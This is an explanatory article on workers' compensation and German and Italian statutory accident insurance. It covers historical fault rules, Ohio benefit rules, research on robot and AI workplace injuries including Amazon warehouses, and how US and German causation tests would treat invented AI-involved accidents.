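# Workers' compensation and statutory accident insurance for injuries involving AI

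## How no-fault accident insurance at work operates

Workers' compensation is insurance that most employers must carry against injuries to their own staff. It pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages of anyone hurt on the job, and it is "no-fault" because nobody has to show that anyone was careless. "Workers' compensation" is the usual name in the United States and Australia. Germany and Italy provide the same kind of insurance through public bodies that employers fund, and there it is called statutory accident insurance.

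American schemes covered nearly 150 million jobs in 2023 and paid out $64.1 billion, a little under half of it for medical care, according to Murphy and Welch's annual statistical survey, *Workers' Compensation* (2026). Employers paid about 98 cents for every $100 of covered wages. The German insurers dealt with 877,000 workplace accidents in 2018 and 189,000 accidents on the way to or from work, according to *Entwicklung und Bedeutung der gesetzlichen Unfallversicherung*, a chapter of a German handbook on statutory accident insurance.

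### Suing the employer

Before no-fault schemes existed, an injured worker's only legal route to compensation was usually to sue the employer for negligence. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, explain that a worker in the United States around 1900 had to prove two things: that the employer had failed to use due care, such as by providing safe equipment, competent coworkers and warnings about dangers, and that this failure was the legal cause of the injury. A worker who proved both could in principle recover a large sum, covering lost wages, medical costs, and pain and suffering.

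But even a negligent employer could avoid liability with any one of three defences, which Witt calls the "unholy trinity" in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*.

- **Assumption of risk** defeated a claim if the danger was ordinary for the job, or if the worker knew about it when taking the job. A steeplejack who fell off a steeple would probably get nothing.
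- **The fellow servant rule** defeated a claim if another worker caused the accident. A miner hurt in a roof fall had no case if a coworker had propped the roof badly.
- **Contributory negligence** defeated a claim if the worker had also been careless, however careless the employer had been. The example Fishback and Kantor give is a motorman who takes a turn too fast and hits a wall.

Few injured workers tested these rules in court. Lawyers cost money, a final decision could take up to four years, and the witnesses often worked for the defendant and feared for their jobs. In Minnesota, 89 percent of fatal cases and 99 percent of temporary disability cases ended without going to court. Fishback and Kantor pooled several surveys of deaths at work and found that about 43 percent of families received nothing from the employer. Including those families, the average payment for the death of a household's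 main earner was roughly 56 percent of one year's earnings.

Unfair courts partly explain those numbers, but much of the harm came from the fault rule itself. In the accident surveys that Fishback and Kantor collected, employers were negligent in 0.2 to 47.8 percent of cases. Even if courts had applied the law perfectly, with no delays and no frightened witnesses, more than half of injured workers would have received nothing.

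### The exchange

Employers disliked the system too. They usually won, but they could not predict the occasional large award, and much of what they spent on liability insurance never reached injured workers.

Germany was the first country to introduce accident insurance for workers, in 1884 under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck. The German handbook describes it as a kind of liability insurance for employers. Employers pay all the contributions, whereas the other branches of German social insurance generally split them between employer and worker. Only workers can draw the benefits. In return, employers are protected against direct claims from them.

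American states first passed employers' liability acts, which removed some of employers' legal defences, but workers still had to prove negligence, as Williams and Barth point out in *Historical Development of Workmen’s Compensation*. New York went further in 1910 with a no-fault law for certain very risky jobs. The state's court of appeals struck it down the next year as a deprivation of property without due process. Kansas and Washington passed laws in 1911 that survived challenge, and Witt counts thirty-nine states that had followed New York by the end of the decade. Mississippi was the last of the 48 contiguous states to pass such a law, in 1948.

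Americans often call the deal behind workers' compensation the "grand bargain". Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, treat it as a contract that employers and workers make before any accident happens. The employer promises specified benefits for all accidents arising from the job, including those that are nobody's fault or the worker's own. In return, the worker gives up the right to sue for negligence. The worker is then certain of receiving a limited amount of money, and the employer can forecast its costs.

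Lawyers call the employer's protection from lawsuits "exclusive remedy". An insured worker can get only the statutory benefits from the employer for a covered injury, with some exceptions, such as intentional harm in some states. This protection can extend to injuries that the benefits don't cover. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4123.74* (1993) shields an employer that has paid its premiums from damages for a work injury or disease "whether or not" the scheme compensates it, so an Ohio worker can lose the right to sue the employer for damages and still get no benefits.

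Employers paid for the new benefits, but Kantor and Fishback (1998) argue that they could pass some of the cost on to workers through lower wages. In their account, workers still came out ahead, because in the early twentieth century they had trouble buying as much private accident cover as they wanted. Whether the deal between employers and workers still holds is also disputed. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Workers’ Compensation* (2024) cites the scholars Emily Spieler and John Burton, who think that recent state laws cutting back benefits are undermining it.

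### One injury, from report to last payment

Ohio is a good place to follow a claim, because its rules are easy to find and a single public agency insures most of its employers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, mention a worker who reached under an automated guided vehicle, a driverless cart, to get at a safety switch. The wheel moved and ran over his hand. Suppose that a worker in the same position has a broken hand, earns a steady $1,000 a week and stays off work for sixteen weeks. (The wage and the sixteen weeks are invented.)

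The worker tells the employer, and a First Report of Injury goes to the Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation. The deadline is one year from the accident, according to the legal guide Flow Lawyers, and the bureau aims to decide within four weeks, according to Atticus, another legal guide. The bureau must decide whether the injury happened in the course of the job and arose out of it. Even if it was foolish to reach under the cart, that has little effect on the claim, whereas in 1900 it could have lost the worker the case.

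Once the bureau accepts the claim, several kinds of payment are possible. *Workers’ Compensation Benefits* (Rowland, 2023), a briefing for Ohio legislators, describes them.

| Benefit | Situation | What Ohio pays |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Any accepted injury | Necessary treatment, hospital care and medicines |
| Temporary total disability | The worker cannot do the job for now | 72% of the weekly wage for 12 weeks, then 66.67%, up to a weekly maximum |
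| Wage loss | The worker comes back to a different job at lower pay | Part of the difference |
| Permanent partial disability | Lasting damage, but the worker can still work | A set number of weekly payments |
| Permanent total disability | The worker can no longer hold a sustained job | 66.67% of the weekly wage within limits, potentially for life |
| Death | The worker leaves dependants | Generally 66.67% of the weekly wage within limits, plus up to $7,500 for the funeral |

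For the broken hand, the main benefit after medical bills is temporary total disability. The worker gets $720 a week for twelve weeks and about $667 a week for the last four, a total of roughly $11,300 against $16,000 in lost wages. The benefits are tax-exempt, so the loss in take-home pay is smaller. Workers with short absences recover a smaller share of their wages, because Ohio pays nothing for the first week unless the disability lasts two weeks. A worker who returns after ten days collects wage benefits for only three of them.

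The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4123.56* also specifies when payments end. They stop when the worker returns to work, when the treating doctor or nurse states in writing that the worker can do the old job again, when someone offers work within the worker's physical limits, or when the injury has healed as much as it will. An employer that pays claims itself and disagrees with the doctor must request a hearing and keep paying until the hearing officer decides.

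If the hand never fully recovers, the worker can receive compensation for permanent partial disability. For the loss of a listed body part, Ohio pays the statewide average wage for a fixed period, from 15 weeks for a little finger to 225 weeks for an arm. For other lasting damage, the bureau sets a percentage of disability and pays for that percentage of 200 weeks, so a 10 percent disability brings 20 weeks of payments. These weekly payments are two-thirds of the worker's own wage, capped at a third of the statewide average, so the cap reduces payments for anyone who earns more than half the average wage.

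None of the benefits in the table covers pain and suffering. Permanent partial disability comes about as close as the scheme gets, and Rowland describes it as closer to damages than to wage replacement. A worker who won a negligence suit could, in principle, recover the other $4,700 in wages and a sum for pain. The Ohio worker gives up that chance in return for a cheque that arrives within weeks and does not depend on winning a lawsuit.

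Other states follow the same pattern with different numbers. The average replacement rate is about two-thirds of gross pay, but the weekly ceilings vary widely. For injuries from July 2026, the Social Security Administration's *Chart of States’ Maximum Workers’ Compensation (WC) Benefits* (2026) lists ceilings of $2,431 in Iowa and $878 in Indiana. At a two-thirds rate, the Indiana ceiling reduces benefits for anyone who earns more than about $1,317 a week.

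Most claims never lead to wage benefits. Insurers separate medical-only claims, which involve treatment and little or no time off, from lost-time claims, where the absence is long enough to trigger wage payments. In Ohio the threshold is eight days. The National Academy of Social Insurance reports that medical-only claims made up just over three-quarters of all claims nationally in 2020 but only 8 percent of the cost.

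### Four ways to organise the insurance

In most US states, employers buy cover from private insurers, which paid 55.6 percent of all US workers' compensation benefits in 2023. The premium varies with the risk. Some employers pay a lower premium by taking a policy with a deductible, under which they reimburse the insurer for claims up to an agreed amount. Many large firms pay claims themselves instead of buying insurance, once they have shown the state that they can afford to. In Pennsylvania, private insurers compete with a public fund, and state law sets the wage benefit for all of them at two-thirds of the weekly wage, up to $1,394 for injuries in 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry's *Statewide Average Weekly Wage (SAWW) Announced*. Insurers can therefore compete for employers' business, but not by offering smaller benefits.

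Workers' compensation does not cover every worker. Texas and South Dakota let employers opt out. Most states exclude independent contractors, and farm and domestic workers often lack coverage too.

**Ohio** is one of four states with an exclusive state fund, so private insurers may not sell workers' compensation cover there. An employer insures with the state bureau or, if it is financially strong enough, pays its own claims. The bureau covers more than 250,000 employers and about two-thirds of the state's workers, and Suresh and colleagues call it the largest state-run system in the country. Because the bureau keeps all its claims in one large file, they could search twenty years of injuries for the word "robot".

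**Germany** assigns this insurance to the Berufsgenossenschaften, self-governing, non-profit public bodies that each insure one branch of industry. Employers and workers run them jointly. They also work to prevent accidents and can issue binding safety rules for their branch. They cover occupational diseases, which develop through work over time, but recognition is much harder to get for these than for accidents. The German handbook gives a recognition rate of 21 percent for the 82,000 suspected cases reported in 2018.

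**Italy** has one national public insurer, INAIL. Faioli explains in *Assessing Risks and Liabilities of AI-Powered Robots in the Workplace* that the law protects activities that legislators chose to treat as dangerous. Workers are covered if they use a machine that the law lists or do an activity on a separate list, whatever machines that activity involves. The list of activities cannot be extended by analogy to similar ones. American law has no equivalent lists, and whether an injury came from the job is decided case by case.

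Italy's version of the bargain also protects the employer less. INAIL pays an indemnity smaller than the full damage, and the worker can sue the employer under the civil code for the kinds of harm that INAIL does not cover at all. The employer is supposed to be immune for the rest. Faioli thinks little of this immunity remains in practice, because it does not apply when a court finds that an offence by the employer or a supervisor caused the accident, and Italian courts treat a breach of safety duties that injures someone as an offence.

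### Getting the money back, and setting the price

An insurer that pays a claim can sometimes recover the money from whoever is legally responsible for the injury, a right called recourse. In the United States, the responsible party is normally someone other than the employer. The worker with the broken hand could bring a third-party claim against the maker of the cart, and the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4123.931* gives an insurer that has paid benefits a share in that claim, which lawyers call subrogation. In Italy, the insurer, INAIL, can also bring a recovery action against the employer if negligence by the employer or a supervisor caused the accident. Faioli describes this action as an incentive to take safety seriously.

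Experience rating adjusts an employer's premium based on its past claims. The local broadcaster WCSM reports that premiums for public employers in Ohio depend on the expected cost of claims in their industry and on their own recent claims, among other things. Two employers that do the same work can therefore pay different premiums for the same cover. An employer that insures itself pays for every injury directly, so it needs no such adjustment.

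## What is known about injuries from robots and AI at work

The largest collection of robot injury claims so far comes from Ohio's claims file. Suresh and colleagues searched the short description attached to each claim from 2001 to 2020 for "robot", its misspellings, and related terms such as "cobot" (a robot meant to work beside people), "driverless", "exoskel" and "drone". The search returned 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers independently scored each one from definitely robot-related to definitely not, then discussed the uncertain ones until they agreed. They kept 1,076 claims, about 54 a year.

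Most of these injuries were minor. The median claim cost $532, and 85 percent of claims were medical-only. Together the claims cost more than $8.3 million, about half of which went to claims from six people.

| Type of claim | Claims | Share of total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-only | 917 | 9.0% | $816 |
| Temporary total disability | 70 | 19.7% | $23,418 |
| Permanent partial disability | 35 | 3.4% | $8,007 |
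| Permanent partial and temporary total disability | 35 | 15.9% | $37,762 |
| Permanent total disability | 6 | 49.0% | $677,737 |
| Death | 1 | 1.9% | $154,863 |
| Lost-time, type unknown | 12 | 1.1% | $7,840 |

Lost-time claims make up 91 percent of the cost of robot injury claims, a similar share to that in workers' compensation generally. In the smaller categories, a few bad accidents can dominate the figures. Construction has the highest average cost of any sector, at $85,821, but that average comes from 15 claims, and five falls account for 99 percent of the total cost.

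"Robot-related" is also a broad label. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 58 percent of the claims. Another 21 percent were strains and similar injuries, for instance from lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading a machine, and 11 percent were falls, slips and trips. In 202 claims the robot had no power at the time. Suresh and colleagues class three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative", but that category includes assembly, welding and material handling, so the figure doesn't mean that new-style cobots injured most of these workers. Fixed robots accounted for 87 percent of the claims and mobile ones for 6 percent.

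Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the twenty years, and lost-time claims by 61 percent. Suresh and colleagues think better robot safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but a count of claims can't show whether they did. The researchers lacked reliable headcounts for some employers, so they could not calculate injuries per worker, let alone per robot. Claims would also fall if factories employed fewer people, and the series ends in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted work.

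The count is certainly too low. Most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves, so their claims are missing, and industrial robots have been most common in large plants. Some injured workers never file, because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. The sector labels can also be misleading. Of the 158 claims in the services sector, 114 came from temporary staffing agencies, and 98 of those workers were hurt in manufacturing workplaces.

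### Deaths and severe injuries

Robots rarely kill workers. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, used a similar keyword search of the federal census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths in 26 years, with no clear trend. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them. In 32 cases the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power, and in 24 somebody was doing maintenance on the robot. Where the record describes the maintenance, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In one death that federal investigators examined, the worker was trying to pull debris out of a laser-guided forklift when it restarted.

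Most of these are a familiar kind of factory accident, in which someone reaches into a machine that still has power. Layne recommends traditional precautions, which are to keep people out of the robot's cage and to shut off and lock the power before anyone goes in.

Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) studied nonfatal injuries using the severe injury reports that employers file with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Their paper, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

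Such totals depend heavily on how severe an injury must be to be recorded. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured people working with robots in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, or 27 to 49 a year. Ohio alone averaged more claims than that, probably because its records include $500 cuts and bruises that never reach the Korean statistics, rather than because robots hurt more people in Ohio.

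### Robot adoption and injury rates

A count of robot injuries leaves out the injuries that robots prevent. For example, when a robot takes over lifting car doors, the back injuries that workers avoid produce no claims. To capture both effects, economists compare overall injury rates in places or industries that have more robots with rates in those that have fewer.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, studied how robots affected workplace injuries in the United States from 2005 to 2011, using OSHA injury data from individual workplaces. They didn't know which workplaces had robots, so they estimated each local area's exposure. For each industry, they multiplied the share of the area's workers employed in it in 1990 by the industry's national number of robots per 1,000 workers, then added up the results. If a tenth of an area's workers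 made cars, and car-making had 50 robots per 1,000 workers nationally, car-making would add 5 robots per 1,000 workers to the area's exposure. American firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect injuries, such as a boom in orders. To account for this, they used robot adoption in nine European countries to predict adoption in the same American industries.

One study found that an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers (one standard deviation) reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year, from an average of 7.1. Injuries that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer fell by 0.84, from an average of 4.2. The whole effect came from manufacturing. In the late 1990s, injuries had not been falling faster in the areas that later gained more robots, which makes it more plausible that robots caused the reduction.

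The improvement does not extend to injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, for which the estimate is slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample also over-represents larger workplaces in hazardous industries, so the results may not apply to a small shop with one robot arm.

The German half of the same study follows individuals in a long-running household survey. It finds that the same relative increase in exposure reduced reported disability by 5 percent and physically demanding work by 4 percent. These results are often quoted alongside the American ones, but they measure different outcomes, and neither is a count of accidents.

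Robots may have reduced non-fatal injuries but increased deaths. Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, used a similar method on 33 American states and estimated that 10 percent more robot exposure is associated with 0.9 percent fewer non-fatal injuries but 1.3 percent more fatal ones. For 1996 to 2010, that is about 33,000 fewer non-fatal injuries and 42 more deaths a year. They conclude that robots brought a net health benefit at work, even after assigning a high monetary value to each death.

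The 42 deaths are hard to reconcile with Layne's count, which comes to fewer than two a year. Keyword searches miss some cases, but surely not that many. Robots might make the remaining human work deadlier, and Ang and colleagues find an effect for deaths involving tools and equipment, a category that includes ladders. Alternatively, the state comparison might reflect something other than robots. Until someone traces the extra deaths to workplaces, the estimate is weak evidence that robots kill more workers than the counts indicate.

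European results are more favourable, with caveats. In *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic (2025) found that a 10 percent increase in robots in manufacturing from 2011 to 2019 reduced injuries by 1.96 percent and deaths by 0.066 percent. The sample covers 15 industries in 18 countries, according to the technology think tank ITIF (2025). *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, a later account by the same researchers for the robot industry's trade association, IFR, attributes a 3.2 percent fall in injury rates and a 4.3 percent fall in death rates to the growth in robot adoption. The figure for deaths in particular differs a lot between versions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

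The benefit appears only in high-tech industries such as electronics and pharmaceuticals. The researchers found no improvement in low-tech manufacturing, where most of the accidents happen. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (2025) reports gains in countries with strong unions and worker protections, such as Finland, Denmark and Belgium, smaller gains in a middle group that includes Germany and Italy, and no significant effect in countries such as Poland and Greece. The researchers attribute this pattern to firms that compete on cost, which use robots to speed up work and skimp on training. This remains an interpretation, because countries with strong unions differ from the others in many ways.

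### Amazon's warehouses

The argument about Amazon also centres on speed. In its robotic warehouses, machines bring tall containers of goods to workers, who pick out items at a workstation. Amazon, which has more than 750,000 mobile robots, argues that this spares workers a lot of walking, bending and twisting.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compares injuries in warehouses with and without robots, using yearly records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robotic centres had 40 percent fewer severe injuries, meaning injuries that made someone miss work, but 77 percent more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains that might put a worker on light duties.

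Total injuries rise if a traditional warehouse starts with more than about half as many non-severe injuries as severe ones. In a hypothetical warehouse that began with four of each per 100 workers, the total would rise from eight to about nine and a half.

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise to a faster pace. During rushes such as Prime Day and Black Friday, sprains and strains increased more than cuts and fractures at robotic centres. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the robots are there all year but the workload changes. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, a summary from Greenwood's university, people at robotic sites called the work less exhausting but more repetitive, and some described targets two to three times higher than at traditional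 sites. People who post online about their jobs are not a random sample, but these posts contain both praise and complaints.

Amazon's own figures for 2022, reported by GeekWire, show no such trade-off. Robotic sites had 15 percent fewer recordable injuries (roughly, those that need more than first aid) and 18 percent fewer lost-time injuries than other sites. These figures come from a later year, and conditions may have improved. But robotic and non-robotic sites also handle different goods. Amazon sends larger items to separate fulfilment centres and uses robots at some of the centres for smaller ones. Heavy items can injure workers with or without robots, so a simple comparison of sites could make robots look safer than they are.

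The political dispute has been about Amazon's overall injury rate. The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the staff of the committee's Democratic-led majority, puts that rate at 6.54 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2023, against 4.8 for the warehouse industry. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, where the rate was 5.4. The committee objects that Amazon runs 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of that size and employs nearly 80 percent of their workers. The objection is fair, because the 5.4 rate largely reflects Amazon's own injuries.

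The gap between Amazon and its rivals is weak evidence about robots, because the companies differ in many other ways. The committee's evidence on speed is more useful. During the pandemic Amazon stopped disciplining workers who missed their speed targets and gave people more time off. An internal team called Project Soteria found that both changes lowered the risk of injury and asked to keep them. Senior leaders refused, citing productivity and on-time delivery. A second internal team later suggested that injuries came from workers' "frailty" instead, and Amazon told the committee that this analysis was the accurate one. Another team, Project Elderwand, calculated how many times per shift a worker in one picking job could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose, but Amazon didn't adopt that limit.

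Much of the Senate HELP Committee's other evidence comes from 135 interviews with current and former workers, many of whom probably have a grievance. Amazon supplied only 285 documents, nearly half of them first-aid training materials. The committee and Amazon also disagree about how many injuries go unrecorded. In an interim report, the committee gave a rate of just under 45 injuries per 100 workers around Prime Day 2019, including minor ones that Amazon need not report. Amazon called the claim of systematic under-reporting false, according to the safety magazine ISHN, and pointed to a six-month OSHA investigation that had found no "intentional, willful, or systemic errors".

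Robots seem to have shifted injuries in opposite directions in the two settings. In Gihleb and colleagues' sample, total injuries fell, but injuries with days off work did not. In Amazon's warehouses, injuries with days off fell and milder ones rose. The two settings use different robots, which leave people with different work. A welding robot takes over the dangerous task, while a robot that fetches shelves leaves a person picking items faster than before.

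Days off are also a flawed measure of how badly someone is hurt. Amazon describes lost-time injuries as those it cannot accommodate by restricting a worker's duties. An employer with plenty of light work will therefore record fewer lost-time injuries, even if its workers are hurt just as badly.

### Why the records rarely show AI

Claims researchers have to find robot injuries by searching written descriptions for keywords. Layne notes that the federal codes for the source of an injury had no separate category for robots, so surgical robots, for example, shared a code with many other kinds of medical equipment. Of the 41 deaths in Layne's study, 36 had the word "robot" in the description, and other keywords found the remaining five. Investigators in Washington State also search their injury records by keyword, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*.

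The descriptions are also short. Ohio's are one to three sentences long. In 55 percent of claims, Suresh and colleagues could not tell from the description whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third they could not tell whether it had power. Descriptions that omit such basic facts are unlikely to show whether a robot's vision software failed to detect a hand.

An injury claim can easily omit the machine involved. In 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, includes the case but lists the machine's maker as unknown. A claim from that accident could accurately say only that the worker breathed in pepper spray, so a search for "robot" would not find it.

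Not all robots use AI, either. Many industrial arms repeat a programmed movement, and someone who is hurt reaching into the path of one has not suffered an AI injury in any useful sense. The Ohio count therefore includes many injuries that had nothing to do with AI and omits most of those involving AI that was not part of a robot.

This second group includes AI assistance systems and algorithmic management. The Ohio search terms included "machine vision" and "collision avoid", but not "AI", "algorithm" or "software". If a program raises a picker's hourly target and the picker's shoulder gives out a month later, the claim will probably describe a shoulder injury from lifting boxes, and a clerk will code it as overexertion. The claim record won't mention the target, although the employer's own system may have logged it to the second. The Senate committee describes such software in Amazon's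 warehouses, where it tracks each worker's speed and starts disciplinary action when someone falls behind. Whether workers' compensation covers the resulting injuries is a separate legal question.

Some possible harms never become claims. Gihleb and colleagues found that areas of the United States with more robots had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more days of poor mental health, which they think may reflect fear of losing work. They found no such effect on mental health in Germany, where robots did not cause the same job losses.

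The robot counts also end before recent advances in AI-controlled robots. Layne's series ends in 2017, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the severe injury reports in 2022. None has a separate category for humanoid robots. Mobile robots were involved in 64 Ohio claims, 7 deaths and 23 severe accidents. They make up a much larger share of the severe accidents than of the Ohio claims, perhaps because the severe injury reports cover more recent years, but this is only a guess because the two systems record such different injuries.

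Suresh and colleagues suggest one easy improvement, recording the robot's model number when someone gets hurt. That would let investigators at least connect injuries from the same model at different employers. To learn whether AI contributed, they would also need to know which version of the software was running and what it had just done. The employer or the manufacturer usually has that information.

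## The view that existing schemes already cover AI injuries

Gaps in the records make AI injuries hard to count, but they may not stop an injured worker from getting paid. Many employment lawyers and insurers see a robot or an AI system as one more tool, and workers' compensation covers tool injuries regardless of why the tool failed. The American law firm Littler, which advises employers, made this argument in its 2014 report *The Transformation of the Workplace Through Robotics, Artificial Intelligence, and Automation*. The report treats injuries from robots the same as injuries from "a hammer, wrench, or computer keyboard", as long as they happen in the course of the job.

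AI assistance systems give advice, so a co-worker is a better comparison for them than a hammer. Gail Gottherer, a lawyer interviewed by the trade magazine Carrier Management, expects schemes to handle a robot injury much like one that a co-worker caused. A worker who is injured because a colleague wrongly told him that the power was off can already get benefits. On this view, he could also get them if the wrong answer came from software.

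Littler's clients have an interest in this conclusion, because an employer whose worker qualifies for benefits is usually safe from a lawsuit. But Hoffmann Work Comp, a Missouri firm that represents injured workers, agrees, telling people hurt by robots that the "short answer is yes". The Ohio claims that Suresh and colleagues collected also went through the ordinary procedure, with no special rules for robots.

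To claim benefits, the worker therefore has to prove very little about the AI. She doesn't have to show that the robot had a defect, that anyone could have foreseen its behaviour, or how its model produced that behaviour. All of this could matter if she sued the manufacturer. Littler expects such lawsuits to need costly experts, and the law-firm network Primerus warns that opaque algorithms can make it hard to find out why a system failed.

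This argument works best for sudden accidents. Injuries that build up over months, and mental injuries, are harder to fit into the schemes.

### Two accidents

Two invented cases show what a worker does have to prove.

A warehouse picker reaches for a box while a mobile robot carries a shelf past her. The robot turns too early, hits her arm and breaks her wrist. A machine-learning system plans the robot's routes, and neither the warehouse operator nor the manufacturer can explain why it turned early.

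A factory maintenance technician has to replace a damaged switch. He asks the AI assistant his employer has given him whether the circuit is isolated, meaning disconnected from the power supply. The assistant answers that it is, but the circuit is live. He touches a conductor without testing it first, and the shock burns his hand.

### The American tests

American workers have to show that an injury happened "in the course of" employment and that it "arose out of" employment. The first requirement concerns the time, place and circumstances of the injury, according to the Illinois Supreme Court's *McAllister v. Illinois Workers' Compensation Commission* (2020). Both workers were on shift, at their workplace and doing their jobs, so they meet it easily.

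"Arising out of" concerns the cause of the injury. The usual method, described in *Larson's Summary of Recent Developments in Workers' Compensation (March 2019)* (Robinson, 2019), is to sort risks into three groups. Employment risks come with the job. Personal risks, such as epilepsy or a private enemy, come with the worker. Neutral risks, such as lightning or a stray bullet, have no particular connection to either.

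The picker's broken wrist comes from an employment risk. The Colorado Supreme Court's *City of Brighton and CIRSA v. Helen M. Rodriguez* (2014) gives the example of an industrial machine that broke down and cut off part of a worker's finger, and calls the causal link in such cases "intuitive and obvious". That reasoning does not depend on why the machine broke down.

The technician's case needs one more step of argument, because electricity burned him and the AI only gave him a false belief. Illinois treats a risk as part of the job if the worker was doing something that the employer had instructed, that the law required, or that the employer might reasonably expect as part of the worker's duties. In *McAllister*, a sous-chef hurt his knee as he stood up after looking for a colleague's misplaced pan of carrots. The court held that his employer could reasonably expect him to look for the pan,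 so he was entitled to benefits. A court that follows *McAllister* is unlikely to refuse a technician who touched a wire while replacing a switch. He should have tested the circuit, but carelessness doesn't defeat a no-fault claim.

### When nobody knows the cause

Neither case needs the special rules for neutral risks, but those rules are the best evidence that a worker can win a claim without explaining what an AI system did.

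Helen Rodriguez, an events coordinator for the City of Brighton, fell down a dry, unobstructed flight of stairs on the way to her office. Neither she nor the two colleagues who saw the fall could explain it. Doctors later found four brain aneurysms, but the judge who heard the evidence decided that they had not caused the fall. The Colorado Supreme Court classed an unexplained fall as a neutral risk and applied the "positional-risk" or "but-for" test. Under that test, her injury arose out of her employment because she would not have fallen there if her job had not put her on those stairs. The court added that requiring proof of a fall's exact mechanism would conflict with a no-fault statute.

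In *King Soopers v ICAO*, the Colorado Court of Appeals later extended this reasoning from unexplained falls to unexplained injuries in general, if no personal risk accounts for them. The employees in both cases had harder claims to prove than the picker does, because the cause of her broken wrist is known and only the reason for the robot's turn is unexplained. She should not have to explain that turn to be compensated, since Rodriguez did not have to explain her fall.

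Other states are stricter about neutral risks. Illinois has declined to adopt the positional-risk test and uses an "increased-risk" test, under which the worker must have faced the danger to a greater degree than the general public. A job can increase the risk by making the danger worse or by exposing the worker to it more often. In a case on the Illinois Courts website, a woman slipped on wet pavement at her employer's premises on her way to lunch, and the state's compensation commission refused her benefits because her job had not increased that risk.

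The difference could matter as robots spread into public places. If another company's delivery robot hit a worker on the pavement, in Colorado it would probably be enough that the worker was there on a work errand. In Illinois, a courier who walks the streets all day could argue that the job increased the risk, but an office worker who went out once to post a letter might struggle to show this. Justice Eid, dissenting in the Colorado Supreme Court, cited a North Dakota ruling that rejects positional-risk reasoning altogether.

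Ohio and Oregon require a worker with an unexplained fall to rule out personal causes, such as a fainting spell. Suppose a colleague finds the picker unconscious beside the robot, and she remembers nothing. She would have a good claim in Colorado unless the evidence pointed to a medical cause, but in Ohio she would have to rule one out. The robot's log might be the only way to show that the robot hit her.

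One reason to doubt that AI changes nothing is that claims may require different evidence. For *Is workers' comp ready for AI in the workplace?*, Snape (2026) interviewed Chris Raimondo, an insurance consultant at EY, who expects claims to depend increasingly on sensor logs, manufacturers' data and the evaluation of software fault. Raimondo is probably right about the logs, at least when there are no witnesses. Software fault matters much less to the worker's own claim, and mainly to an insurer seeking repayment from the manufacturer.

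### The German test

German law has a different test for causation. The Bundessozialgericht (2024), Germany's highest court for social insurance, restated the requirements for an accident at work. The person's activity at the time of the accident must have been part of the insured work. That activity must have led to a sudden event that acted on the body from outside, and the event must have caused the injury.

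The court decides whether an activity belonged to the work by looking at the last small action before the accident. It asks whether the person meant that action to serve the business, and whether the circumstances confirm this. The underlying facts must be proved to near certainty, so the test can be hard to meet when there are no witnesses.

The "theory of the essential condition" governs the causal links. According to the legal publisher Haufe, it starts with a broad idea of cause, which includes every event without which the injury would not have happened. That would include the picker's decision to get up that morning, so the court narrows the causes by making a value judgement about whether the insured cause was "essential".

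It reaches that judgement only after someone has established that an uninsured cause also contributed, according to court headnotes published by DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers. Typical uninsured causes are an illness, a mixture of work and private activity, a brief interruption of work, and a danger the worker brought along.

Neither invented accident has a competing cause of this kind. The picker was reaching for a box her employer wanted, and the robot was part of the workplace. The technician's last action was touching a conductor to replace a switch. A software error may have contributed to both accidents, but it came from the employer's equipment, so it doesn't compete with the work as a cause.

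### Where cover becomes doubtful

Suppose the technician's employer has banned public chatbots, and he asks one on his own phone instead of using the company's assistant. Under Germany's accident insurance code, breaking a prohibition does not in itself rule out a claim. The focus on the last action also helps him, because he got the shock while replacing the switch, not while using his phone.

In Illinois he could argue that his employer had told him to replace the switch and that the ban only restricted how he did it. That is a good argument, but some states, including Colorado, reduce benefits when a worker wilfully breaks a safety rule. The outcome there would depend largely on whether the ban was a safety rule or was meant to protect company data.

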